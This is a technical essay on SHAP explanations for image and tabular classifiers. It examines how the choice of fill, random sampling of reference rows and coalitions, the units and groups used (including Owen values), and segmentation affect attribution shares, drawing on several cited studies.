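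Causal ordering seems hard to apply to photographs, since a road doesn't cause the sign beside it in any simple sense. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives image classification as an example of a task in which causal relationships may not apply. It recommends conditional fill for such tasks if the joint distribution of the features can be estimated with reasonable accuracy, but notes that this is hard when the data have many dimensions. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 dimensions, so conditional fill is very hard to do well for images, even though that is where it is most attractive.

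Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither fill is better in general, and that the choice depends on the application and on whether the user needs an explanation that is true to the model or to the data. This is the most useful position for region shares, because people ask two different questions about them. The first is whether the classifier uses the surroundings. This is a question about the model, and conditional fill can give the wrong answer, as the motorway example shows. The second is how much the surroundings tell us about the classifier's output, which is also a question about the data, so conditional fill is appropriate. Most people who publish a region share as evidence of what a model relies on are asking the first question, so they need marginal fill and have to deal with the unrealistic inputs it produces.

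### Ruling out impossible records

For tables, *RelShap* uses the rules of the source database to remove some impossible inputs without modelling the whole distribution. In its example, a lender has rejected a 35-year-old loan applicant. The table contains both age and life stage (young, middle or older), and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP ignores this rule, so it may keep the age of 35 and fill in the rest from a 63-year-old, which produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

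RelShap looks for such rules in the database's structure, the query that built the table and the data. Whenever SHAP keeps an age of 35, RelShap sets the life stage to "middle" and draws the remaining features from the reference record as usual. A stricter mode traces the rows of the table back to the original records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so keeping that age also determines the employment status and the total amount of the transactions. Two applicants are 63, so keeping that age would not determine a unique record.

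The effect on the explanation is large. Under Kernel SHAP, life stage has a value of +0.2299 and ranks first. Under both versions of RelShap, its value is exactly zero and age ranks first. Sampling error did not cause this difference, because all three calculations used every coalition and every reference record. The researchers caution that a redundant feature will not always get exactly zero.

*RelShap* presents the new ranking as more faithful to the process that generated the data, and reports that the method found the dominant feature in controlled tests where Kernel SHAP and a conditional version of SHAP did not. However, the zero is misleading about which features the model uses. In an exact calculation with marginal fill, a feature that the model ignores gets zero, so the value of +0.2299 proves that the model responds to life stage. RelShap's zero means that life stage tells us nothing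 more once we know the age. An engineer who corrupted or deleted that column because of the zero could break the model.

This approach is hard to apply to photographs because no database rule specifies which colours may appear next to a given patch of road, and few patches determine any other patch exactly.

### What can fill a hole in a picture?

Four kinds of fill are common for images.

| Fill | What goes into the hole | Main weakness |
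|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The same colour everywhere, often grey or black | Looks unlike the training images, and the outline of the hole stays visible |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the removed part | Some of the removed evidence is still there |
| Inpainting | A plausible reconstruction from the rest of the picture | Can put the removed object back |
| Real patch | The same area of a reference photograph | Creates hard edges and can bring in other objects |

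Constant colours and real patches are marginal fills, since neither depends on what remains in the picture. Inpainting is an attempt at a conditional fill. A blur is neither marginal nor conditional, because it is computed from the pixels it is supposed to remove.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) explain in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that blurring or adding noise keeps the picture fairly natural but measures only how the model reacts to a slight corruption. If a classifier can still recognise a blurred sign, blurring it barely changes the classifier's score, so the sign receives little attribution even when the classifier depends on it heavily.

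Inpainting has the opposite fault. If SHAP removes a dog's snout, a good generative model may draw a new one, because dogs' faces usually have snouts. The score then hardly drops, and SHAP gives the snout's credit to the rest of the dog. An inpainter trained on street scenes could likewise put a sign back on an empty pole. The surroundings would then get credit for a sign that they only predict, just as $x_2$ got credit for $x_1$.

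Patches from real photographs avoid both faults but add new content. A patch from another street photograph may contain a different sign, which lowers the score for the correct class by more than the absence of a sign would. Averaging over many photographs reduces the influence of any single patch but doesn't remove the hard edges, which appear in every hybrid.

### When the hole itself changes the prediction

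Missingness bias is the effect of an unnatural fill on a model's prediction. For example, ResNets, a family of convolutional neural networks, become more likely to classify a photograph as a maze or a crossword when small square patches of it are blacked out at random. The networks are responding to the pattern of black squares, not to the loss of the content underneath.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to prevent such errors with a technique called layer masking. They carry a record of the hole through the network instead of painting over the hole once and running the network as usual. Before each layer that combines neighbouring cells, they fill a narrow strip along the inside edge of the hole with the averages of the adjacent cells, so that the layer doesn't respond to an artificial edge. After the layer, they keep only the output cells that still depend on visible parts of the picture.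 Near the end, the network averages only the remaining cells.

Their main tests used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels step by step and recorded the model's accuracy at each step. The figures below are areas under the resulting curves, which amount to the average accuracy over the whole removal process.

| Fill | Patches removed in random order | Most important patches removed first |
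|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches reduced accuracy more than removing the most important ones. The fill would explain this, because important patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole, whereas random patches leave a grid that looks like a crossword. Loss of information would not, since it should make removing the important patches more harmful, as it was with layer masking. Black squares also concentrated the network's answers on far fewer classes than layer masking did, which is further evidence that the fill affects the result.

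The shape of a mask can also reveal the object it removed. A pair of sunglasses blacked out exactly along its outline still looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this effect by masking objects along their outlines, then repeating the test with each mask cut into quarters and the diagonally opposite quarters swapped. The broken mask covers the same area with the same colour, but its shape no longer resembles the object. Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that the outline helped the network least under layer masking. The comparison is imperfect because a broken mask also uncovers parts of the object, but this is equally true for every fill.

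This bias can raise or lower a region's share of attribution. With the sunglasses, the network still gives the right answer when only the surroundings are supposed to be visible, so the surroundings receive too much credit. In other classes, the fill colour pushed the network towards a wrong answer. For example, it often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse under black fill, which makes the surroundings look less useful than they are.

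We can calculate the effect in the first case using the invented traffic-sign picture from earlier, in which the surroundings alone scored 0.20. Suppose half of that score came from the round outline of the hole. Without this clue, the surroundings alone would score 0.10, the same as an empty picture. The sign's value would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, and its share from 81% to 88%.

The bias carries over to explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested LIME, a method that, like Kernel SHAP, removes parts of an image at random and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. They painted the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest in each of 512 images grey and measured the network's accuracy, which should be lower when the ranking is better. Accuracy was 70% when LIME had used black fill, 61% with grey and 33% with layer masking. Painting the patches grey might have favoured the explanations made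 with grey, so the result is fairly strong evidence that layer masking ranked the patches better. The maps made with layer masking also matched the outlines of the objects more closely, but this is weaker evidence because the network may not have relied on the objects.

These experiments used an earlier generation of image classifiers, and the effects may differ in size today. Even then, the training recipe made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained on images that often contained grey patches handled grey holes well, although it still used the holes' shape to recognise classes such as sunglasses. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a collection of patches, were less affected by holes of any colour. These networks can also process an image without the removed patches, so no fill is needed.

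Layer masking and patch omission change how the network runs as well as its input, so the payoff is the output of a slightly modified model. That seems a reasonable trade-off for avoiding images with blanked-out squares, but a researcher who uses either technique should report it as part of the value function.

### Does a stable test score mean a stable share?

A more recent paper, *MorphoSHAP*, compares six fills, using connected light or dark shapes in the image as the players. It tests them on 100 ordinary photographs and 100 satellite images with three network architectures, and gives each fill an insertion score and a deletion score. For the insertion score, the researchers start with the shapes removed, restore them from most to least important according to SHAP, and measure the area under the curve of the classifier's score. A high value means that the top-ranked shapes quickly restore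 the prediction. For the deletion score, they start with the full image and remove the most important shapes first, so a low value is better.

| Fill | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

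*MorphoSHAP* describes the method as highly robust to the choice of fill, except for black, and attributes black's poor result mainly to unnatural inputs among the satellite pictures. Black ranks last on both insertion and deletion, but the two scores disagree on which fill is best. The image's mean colour ranks first on insertion and fifth on deletion, while white ranks fourth on insertion and first on deletion.

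Differences between rows are also hard to interpret because the test uses the same fill as the explanation. When the researchers switch from grey to black, they change both the SHAP values and the pictures used to test them. Black may score badly because it leads SHAP to rank the shapes wrongly, or because a half-restored picture with black holes is hard to classify regardless of the ranking. Separating these two effects would require keeping the test fill constant while changing the fill used for SHAP, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did with grey.

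Even a perfectly stable insertion score would provide little information about region shares, because it depends only on the order of the SHAP values, not their size. In the invented picture, switching from grey fill to a blur lowered the sign's share from 81% to 69%. The sign ranks first under both fills, so the insertion test restores it first both times, and the classifier's score goes from 0.10 to 0.70 to 0.90. The insertion score is identical because the only payoff that changed was for the surroundings alone, which the test doesn't measure.

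The deletion test would detect the change in this case, because it removes the sign first and leaves the surroundings. With only two players, the two tests together cover every coalition. With the 49 blocks of the traffic-sign study, they would cover 98 of the roughly 563 trillion coalitions that the SHAP values depend on.

The scores in the table are also averages, so a change of fill could raise the object's share in half the pictures and lower it in the other half without changing either average. To find out whether a region share depends on the fill, a researcher has to calculate the share itself for each picture under each fill.

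## How much do SHAP results vary when the computation is repeated?

SHAP values can change when an analyst reruns the same software with the same reference population, fill and set of players. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times for one applicant in German Credit, a public data set of about 1,000 borrowers. The model was the same each time and gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but each run used a new random sample of 100 reference applicants. The number of existing credits ranked second among the features in one run and eleventh in another, and its SHAP value ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. No two runs had the same three most important features.

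This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Where the variation comes from

**Reference rows.** Since a SHAP value under marginal fill is an average over single references, a random sample of $n$ reference rows gives only an estimate of it, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n},$$

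where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s single-reference values. Four times as many rows halve the error. An analyst who keeps the single-reference values can calculate it from one run.

When Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, a different random sample gives different values. *RelShap* explains that the software goes through every coalition when its limit on evaluations allows, which removes this source of variation. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, 8 features form 254 coalitions and 16 features form 65,534. Kernel SHAP also forces its values to add up to the correct total, so sampling errors move credit between features without changing the sum.

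Training a neural network usually involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, so repeating it may produce a network that is just as accurate but relies on different features. The SHAP values then differ because the models differ, and both explanations can be correct. Using more reference rows or coalitions will not remove this difference.

The traffic-sign study used a single baseline of zeros, so it had no reference rows to sample. Its attribution share of 0.8021 could still change with another sample of 1,000 coalitions or another training run.

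### Separating the sources

Hwang and colleagues measured the variation on four data sets with five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. To measure the effect of training, they changed the training seed and kept SHAP's seed fixed. They then kept one trained model and changed SHAP's seed, which mainly meant drawing new reference rows. They ran each experiment five times and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test record.

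| Data set | Records | Features | What usually changed the explanation more |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining the model |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining the model |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | Rerunning SHAP |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Rerunning SHAP |

The data sets differ in much more than size, so the researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that large data sets make training stable and leave SHAP as the main problem.

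They also did not separate the effect of sampling coalitions from that of sampling reference rows, since Kernel SHAP's seed setting does not control all of its internal randomness, but their evaluation budgets allow a partial separation. On the three data sets with ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP covered every coalition, so the variation between its runs should come from the reference rows alone. This variation was sometimes large. With the FT-Transformer and 100 random reference rows, two runs on Give Me Some Credit had different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons, and the leading feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test borrowers. On Diabetes, these figures were only 5.9% and 11.4%.

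German Credit has too many coalitions to evaluate within the budget of 1,024, so Kernel SHAP had to sample them. This is probably why the top three features still differed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks when the researchers eliminated reference sampling by using all 790 training records. On Diabetes, where Kernel SHAP covered all the coalitions, using the full training set reduced the disagreement to approximately zero.

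More reference rows also reduced disagreement on Give Me Some Credit. With the FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. By the formula above, sixteen times as many rows should cut the standard error to a quarter, but the order of features with similar SHAP values still varied. In some tests, disagreement did not fall steadily as the sample grew.

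Hwang and colleagues tried several alternatives to random rows. Cluster centres gave very repeatable values, but in many tests these were further from the values computed with the full training set. This evidence is weaker for the neural networks, because the model outputs in the two sets of runs did not always match. Compress Then Explain, a method that selects rows to represent the full data closely, reduced disagreement about the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but did slightly worse than random sampling on German Credit and Diabetes.

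Changing the estimator or the fill did not solve the problem either. Permutation SHAP, which adds features in random orders, showed a similar pattern to Kernel SHAP. For the FT-Transformer on Diabetes, two runs of conditional SHAP gave different leading features in 5.2% of comparisons, against 7.1% with marginal fill.

SHAP values for confident predictions varied less in absolute terms when the computation was repeated, but they were also smaller, so minor changes could still reorder them.

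Image explanations typically have more players than these tables have features. The closest case in the study is a data set on irregular heartbeats with 278 features. Kernel SHAP used 100 reference rows and 1,024 coalitions, and kept only ten nonzero values per explanation. Two runs typically shared only about half of their ten features. They disagreed about the leading feature in 34–38% of comparisons and about the top three in 78–84%. The experiment mixes both kinds of sampling error, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the number of features.

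### How much disagreement would chance produce?

Any two random samples will give slightly different values, so Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement with artificial benchmarks. They measured the difference between two lists of SHAP values by Euclidean distance. For the top three features they used the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all listed features that appear on both lists. It is 0 if the sets are identical, 0.5 if one feature changes, 0.8 if two change and 1 if all three do. They also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top.

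For the Euclidean distance benchmark, the researchers divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with 60–80% going on average to a fixed third of them. For the ranking benchmark, they started with one order and disturbed it at random, with the probability of a ranking proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of pairs of features in reversed order and $q$ sets the amount of disturbance. They tried several settings for each benchmark and counted how often real pairs of runs exceeded the lowest average these settings produced.

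The Euclidean distances for the SHAP values almost never exceeded their benchmark. With at least 100 reference rows, no combination of data set, neural network and sampling method had more than about 0.2% of its distances above it. The rankings exceeded their own benchmark much more often, and Hwang and colleagues call this contrast an "illusion of stability".

For 16 features, the formula for the Euclidean benchmark gives a lower limit of about 0.13. A second run could move 0.09, nearly a quarter of the assumed total, from one feature to another without exceeding that limit. If that much moved between the object and its surroundings, the region share would be seriously wrong.

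The ranking benchmark is easy to exceed. Its lower limit for the top three features on German Credit is 0.298, but the smallest possible nonzero distance is 0.5, so changing a single feature exceeds the limit. Even at the mildest setting of $q=0.3$, two rankings drawn from the benchmark model would differ in their top three about 57% of the time, which is more than the 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The researchers also picked values of $q$ around 0.4 because these matched the variation they observed, so the benchmark cannot independently show that this variation is large. They describe it as a reference scale, not a significance test. The plain frequencies are more informative because a borrower can understand a 43% chance that a second run would give a different main reason.

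### An earlier result from hospital records

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept one neural network fixed and varied the reference sample. They used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The patient died in 3,958 of these admissions. The network predicted death from 21 variables, such as age, blood pressure and platelet count, and Deep SHAP explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions that the researchers had set aside. They drew 100 reference samples at each of six sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 records.

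The SHAP values varied much less between repetitions when the reference samples were larger. For age, the variance summed over all explained admissions fell from 153 with 100 reference records to 11 with 1,000. Under the standard-error formula, the variance should fall tenfold, but the actual drop ranged from about 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by total absolute SHAP value over all explained admissions and divided each ranking into quarters. The average Jaccard similarity, which measures how much the variables in a quarter overlap between two rankings, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. To compare the exact order, they adapted BLEU, a machine translation score, to check whether the same variables were next to each other in both rankings. This score rose from 0.432 to 0.644, where 1 would mean identical orders.

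Averaging over thousands of patients doesn't remove this noise, because each simulation compared every patient with the same reference sample. In a linear model, if the sample's mean for a feature is too high, that feature's SHAP value is off by the same amount for every patient.

Both scores were higher for the top and bottom quarters of the ranking than for the middle ones. The researchers take this to mean that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably. Part of the difference may come from how they measured it, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by moving down but can leave a middle quarter in either direction.

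They advise using as large a reference sample as possible, up to the whole training set. Since computing time grows in proportion to the number of reference records, they suggest timing a pilot run with 100 records and scaling up from that to estimate how large a sample is practical. This is good advice for reducing sampling error, but we can't tell from a study of one network on one data set how many records are enough elsewhere.

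### What a larger sample cannot fix

Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, and the feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population. Its SHAP value is $2(x-\mu)$, and the standard error from estimating $\mu$ with $n$ rows is $2\times10/\sqrt n$. For an input with $x=60$, the results with one standard error are:

| Mean of the reference population | 100 rows | 10,000 rows |
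|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ± 2 | 20 ± 0.2 |
| 55 | 10 ± 2 | 10 ± 0.2 |

Moving the population's mean by 5 changes the SHAP value by 10 at either sample size. With 10,000 rows, the analyst can estimate the SHAP value for each population more precisely but still has to choose which population to compare the input with.

A repeatable result can still depend on an unsuitable choice of reference data. Fixing the random seed produces the same number every time but does not make it more accurate. The neutral records that Hentschel proposes involve no random draws, so the same model and data always give the same reference, but that reference still differs from the full population. He warns that the method does not guarantee a lower variance in general.

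The table is consistent with *RelShap*'s claim that using the training data or the full data set as the reference makes little difference, because the paper assumes that their distributions match. In its experiments, the training data make up 80% of the full set, so the two references share most of their records. For the linear model above, if 10,000 records were split at random, switching references would typically change the SHAP value by only about 0.1.

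That arithmetic supports the claim better than the work on manipulated reference data that *RelShap* cites. The cited work shows that mismatched reference data can do harm, which doesn't prove that matched sets of reference data are interchangeable. The California house-price test by Geada and colleagues supports the claim more directly.

*RelShap* explicitly excludes large shifts between populations, such as those that can occur when one hospital trains a model and another uses it. The claim also does not extend to small samples. Hwang and colleagues drew all the random reference samples for a data set from the same training data, so the samples matched in distribution, but the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit still changed in 43% of comparisons. Even with large samples, if a test record contains a value that never occurs in the training data, RelShap's method may be unable to look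 up the other values that its database rules require.

### Stable values, stable rankings and stable shares

Yuan and colleagues measured the stability of SHAP values for single patients and of rankings over all patients. Hwang and colleagues measured the stability of values and rankings for single predictions. Both studies used tabular data rather than images, and neither measured the share of attribution in each region.

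Their results don't carry over directly to shares, because a share can be stable when a ranking is not. If two blocks on a traffic sign have values of 0.11 and 0.10 in one run and those values swap in the next, the ranking changes but the sign's share stays the same. A share can also change while the ranking stays the same. If the sign gets 0.60 and its surroundings 0.20 in one run, then 0.70 and 0.10 in the next, the sign ranks first both times but its share rises from 75% to 87.5%.

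Sampling coalitions causes errors in the attributions of individual blocks, but these errors partly cancel in the sign's share of the attribution. Kernel SHAP keeps the total correct, so if one block gets too much, others get too little. The share changes only when the errors shift attribution between blocks on the sign and blocks outside it.

Errors from sampled reference rows can change both the region's value and the total. Let $\Delta(r)$ again be the gap between the input's output and that of reference $r$, let $s(r)$ be the region's share of that gap, and let $s$ be the share computed from the averaged map. For a reasonably large sample,

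$$\text{SE}(s)\approx\frac{\text{SD}\big[\Delta(r)\,(s(r)-s)\big]}{\sqrt n\;\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)]\big|}.$$

If every reference gives the same share, the numerator is zero and sampling references adds no error. In the earlier two-reference example, the gaps were 10 and 2, the shares of $x_1$ were 40% and 100%, and the combined share was 50%. The products in the numerator are −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is 1, and the average gap is 6. With 100 random draws from the two references, the standard error of the share is about 1.7 percentage points.

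Shares are unreliable for predictions close to the reference average, because the denominator is the average gap between the two. If that gap were 0.6 instead of 6 and the numerator stayed the same, the standard error would be about 17 points. Noise also increases the denominator of shares built from absolute values, even when it cancels in the signed sum.

Averaging shares over thousands of pictures reduces the error from sampling coalitions if the software draws a new sample for each picture. Averaging may not reduce the error from the reference data. If a study compares every picture with the same 100 photographs, any peculiarity of those photographs can shift the shares in the same direction for every picture.

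## Do pixel values add up to a region's contribution?

The SHAP values of the pixels in a region generally don't add up to the value the region would get as a single player, and more computing power doesn't remove the difference, because merging players changes the game from which the values are computed.

### Three units and two answers

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when three units of a picture are all present and 0 otherwise. Units $a$ and $b$ lie inside the region, and $c$ lies outside it. Whatever order the units are added in, the output changes only when the last one is added, so that unit gets all the credit. Each unit comes last in a third of the orders, so its SHAP value is 1/3, and the region's values sum to 2/3.

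If we treat $a$ and $b$ as one player, only two orders remain. The region comes last in one of them, so its value is 1/2. The model, the picture and the fill are unchanged, but the region's share drops from 67% to 50%.

With $n$ units inside the region and $m$ outside, the sum is $n/(n+m)$, the fraction of the units that lie in the region. If only one unit lies outside, an analyst could raise the region's share from 50% to 90% by cutting it into nine units instead of one. On an even grid, the fraction is roughly the region's share of the picture's area. Making the whole grid finer hardly changes it, but using a method that cuts detailed areas into more pieces does.

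Summing can also give a region too little credit. Suppose the classifier needs $c$ and any one of the $n$ units inside the region. Then $c$ gets the credit unless it enters first, so the region's values sum to only $1/(n+1)$.

| When the output is 1 | Sum with 2 units inside | Sum with 9 units inside | Region as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is present | 2/3 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| At least one unit is present | 2/3 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
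| The outside unit and at least one inside unit are present | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/2 |

The last row could describe a network that recognises a traffic sign from any part of it, but only when there is a road behind the sign. Nine blocks on the sign would then receive a total of 10% of the credit, even though the output is 0 without the sign.

The merged value measures what the region adds when it appears as a whole, averaged over an empty picture and one that already shows the surroundings. It needs only four model evaluations, which makes it useful for the test described later. The sum measures what the parts add when they arrive one at a time, mostly in pictures that show some of the sign and some of the road. The merged value is a more direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a sign or its surroundings, but an analyst needs the separate values to find out which part of the sign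 matters.

### When the sum is safe

We can work out exactly which games cause the disagreement. Any payoff can be split into one term for each group of players. The term $m(T)$ is what the players in $T$ add by being present together, beyond what the smaller groups within $T$ already add. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. The payoff of a coalition $S$ is then $v(\varnothing)$ plus the terms of all the groups within $S$, and the Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

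$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Take a term with $p$ units inside the region and $q$ outside. If we add up separate values, the region gets $p/(p+q)$ of the term. If the region is one player, its $p$ units count as one and it gets $1/(1+q)$. The difference is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}-\frac{1}{1+q}=\frac{q\,(p-1)}{(p+q)(1+q)}.$$

The difference is zero if the group lies entirely inside the region ($q=0$) or has only one unit there ($p=1$). In the example where the classifier needs all three units, $p=2$ and $q=1$, so the difference is $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$.

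If the surroundings also become one player, each side gets half of every term that crosses the region's edge. Pairwise terms that cross the edge were already split this way, so the two methods always agree when a game has only single and pairwise terms. When three or more units interact across the edge, the methods generally disagree, although the differences can cancel.

Such interactions can arise just from reporting the output as a probability. Suppose the log-odds of a class start at −4 and each of three units adds 2, with two units inside the region. On the log-odds scale, the region gets 67% of the attribution whether its units' values are summed or it is treated as one player. With zero, one, two and three units present, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. On this scale the sum is still 67%, because the units are interchangeable, but the region gets 72% as one player.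 Explaining the log-odds removes this source of disagreement, though the log-odds of a deep network usually contain interactions of their own.

### What Owen values preserve

The Owen value, which SHAP's partition method uses, offers a compromise. The analyst first sorts the units into groups. The groups then enter in random order, and all members of one group enter, also in random order, before the next group starts. A unit's Owen value is its average contribution over these restricted orders. With $K$ groups, and unit $i$ in a group $G$ of $g$ units,

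$$\phi_i^{O}=\sum_{T}\sum_{S}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\big].$$

Here $T$ ranges over sets of groups other than $G$, $Q_T$ contains all the units in the groups in $T$, and $S$ ranges over sets of units in $G$ other than $i$. The fractions are the probabilities that exactly the groups in $T$ enter before $G$, and that exactly the units in $S$ enter before $i$ within $G$.

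In the three-unit example with $a$ and $b$ in one group, the four remaining orders are $abc$, $bac$, $cab$ and $cba$. Unit $c$ comes last in two of them and gets 1/2, while $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each. Together $a$ and $b$ get 1/2, which is the value of the merged region. The two totals match in any game with one level of groups, because the members of a group enter consecutively and their contributions add up to what the whole group contributes on entry. Owen values therefore keep the merged region's total and also show how it divides within the region.

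The guarantee applies to the groups the analyst used in the calculation, not to an outline drawn afterwards. Suppose a rectangular cut groups $b$ with $c$ and leaves $a$ alone. The Owen values are then 1/2 for $a$ and 1/4 each for $b$ and $c$, so the region's values sum to 3/4, which is further from the merged value of 1/2 than the ordinary sum of 2/3. The partition method cuts images into rectangles, but signs are round or triangular, so its groups will often straddle the sign's edge.

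*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* presents the Owen value as keeping efficiency and additivity while changing the other two Shapley conditions. Symmetry applies only to units in the same group. In our example, the three units have identical roles in the game, but $c$ gets twice as much as $a$ because it is in a group by itself. The grouping is therefore an assumption about the picture that affects the attributions.

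The paper also replaces the null-player condition with one for groups, under which all units of a group get zero if the group never changes the output. It argues that the ordinary condition can wrongly give zero to every pixel in an important patch, because the neighbours of any one pixel make up for its absence. This is mistaken, because a null player must change nothing in any coalition, including those without its neighbours. If every pixel in a patch were a null player, we could add them one by one without ever changing the output, so the patch as a whole would not matter. Owen values also give zero to any null player, since they are averages of its contributions.

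### Rectangles, colours and objects

If groups affect the values, analysts need a way to choose them. O-Shap compares three kinds of segments with plain SHAP. The first is the rectangular grid of the SHAP software. The second comes from SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position. The third is the paper's own "semantic" method, which finds edges in the image and then merges neighbouring segments if the classifier gives them similar scores when each is shown alone.

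The semantic method is meant to be consistent between levels: if the classifier recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in the larger segment that contains it. Rectangles cannot guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add enough clutter to hide the dog. The paper's proof that its own segments do guarantee it assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. This need not be true of a neural network. When the parts interact, the score of the whole can differ greatly from the average, and grouping matters most in those cases.

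The evidence on segment types is only heatmaps for a few example pictures. Semantic segments concentrate the attribution on the object, while rectangles and SLIC produce coarser or more scattered attribution. As with the learned baseline colours, the tidier heatmaps are not necessarily more accurate.

The numerical results are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 classes with object outlines. They compare O-Shap with other explanation methods, not with other segments, so they don't isolate the effect of the segments. O-Shap overlapped more with the outlines than plain SHAP did (0.338 against 0.278), but plain SHAP agreed better with the objects' bounding boxes (0.615 against 0.471). The energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of a map's attribution falls on the object, is the closest of these measures to a region share. The two methods scored almost the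 same on it, at 0.569 and 0.566.

The semantic segments also depend on the classifier, because its scores determine which segments are merged. Two classifiers may therefore produce different segments for the same photograph, and their region shares could differ because of this. Using the same segments for both classifiers avoids this problem.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling and attribution method on 1,000 photographs and three older networks, using close to a billion model runs. They compared a 7-by-7 grid with SLIC, set to produce about 49 segments as well. They scored the combinations with two deletion tests, one removing the least important pixels first and the other the most important first. The score is the classifier's average score in the first test minus its average in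 the second, so higher is better. Each figure below is an average over all tested combinations with the settings shown.

| Segments and attribution | SHAP | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per segment | 14.6% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| SLIC, one value per segment | 17.5% | 17.4% | 18.0% |
| SLIC, smoothed pixel values | 18.3% | 18.2% | 18.8% |

RISE averages the classifier's output over randomly covered pictures. Switching from the grid to SLIC improved SHAP's average score by 2.9 points, while switching methods on the same grid changed the average by at most 1.2. Sampling had an even larger effect. With the largest samples, SHAP averaged 24.0% with random coalitions and 18.8% with a scheme similar to Kernel SHAP's default, which tries the smallest and largest coalitions first. With 50 samples, it averaged 6.8% with random coalitions and 13.3% with the other scheme.

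These results come from a method that is close to SHAP but not identical. The regression given in the paper multiplies the data by Kernel SHAP's weights instead of their square roots and leaves the constant term unweighted, so it would not produce exact Shapley values. The paper's score, like the insertion score described earlier, depends only on the order of the pixels, so it is good evidence that segments affect the ranking but not of how much a region's share would change.

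The smoothed version could also change shares because it gives a pixel near the border between segments a weighted average of their values. At the edge of an object, this moves credit between the object and its surroundings after the attribution is finished. A thin object's share would be the most sensitive to this, because few of its pixels are far from its edge.

### The units and the question in a CT scan

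Organs are an obvious choice of unit in medical images. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explained a network that outlines the spleen and lymph nodes in CT scans for radiotherapy. They used three kinds of unit: whole organs, regular blocks that ignore anatomy, and "hybrid" blocks cut along organ boundaries. The organ version had about nine units, while the block versions typically had several hundred.

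They also changed what SHAP explained. A classifier gives a score for each class, but a segmentation network labels every point in the scan, so the researchers had to reduce its output to one number. Three of their four measures reward agreement with the network's original outline. The fourth penalises points that the network includes only after SHAP has removed parts of the scan.

When the units were whole organs, the three agreement measures produced similar maps. The map for new marks was roughly the reverse, even though the network, scan and units were the same. Brioso and colleagues infer that an organ can both support the correct outline and cause false marks. They call these marks false positives, but their formula counts a mark as false if it falls outside the network's own first outline, rather than a doctor's. The map therefore can't be used to explain why the first outline was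 wrong.

The best choice of unit also depended on the measure. The researchers removed units by SHAP value, first from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and calculated the gap between the two resulting curves on a scale that allows comparison.

| Units | Support for the original outline | Penalty for new marks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 0.678 | 0.526 |
| Regular blocks | 0.834 | 0.483 |
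| Hybrid blocks | 0.811 | 0.665 |

Regular blocks did best at finding what supports the outline and worst at finding what causes new marks. Brioso and colleagues warn that the blocks' high score on the first task doesn't prove they give better explanations. A regular block may contain the spleen or lymph node that the network is trying to outline, and removing that ruins the outline. Blocks can therefore score well because they contain the target, while a doctor may want to know which surrounding organs influenced the network.

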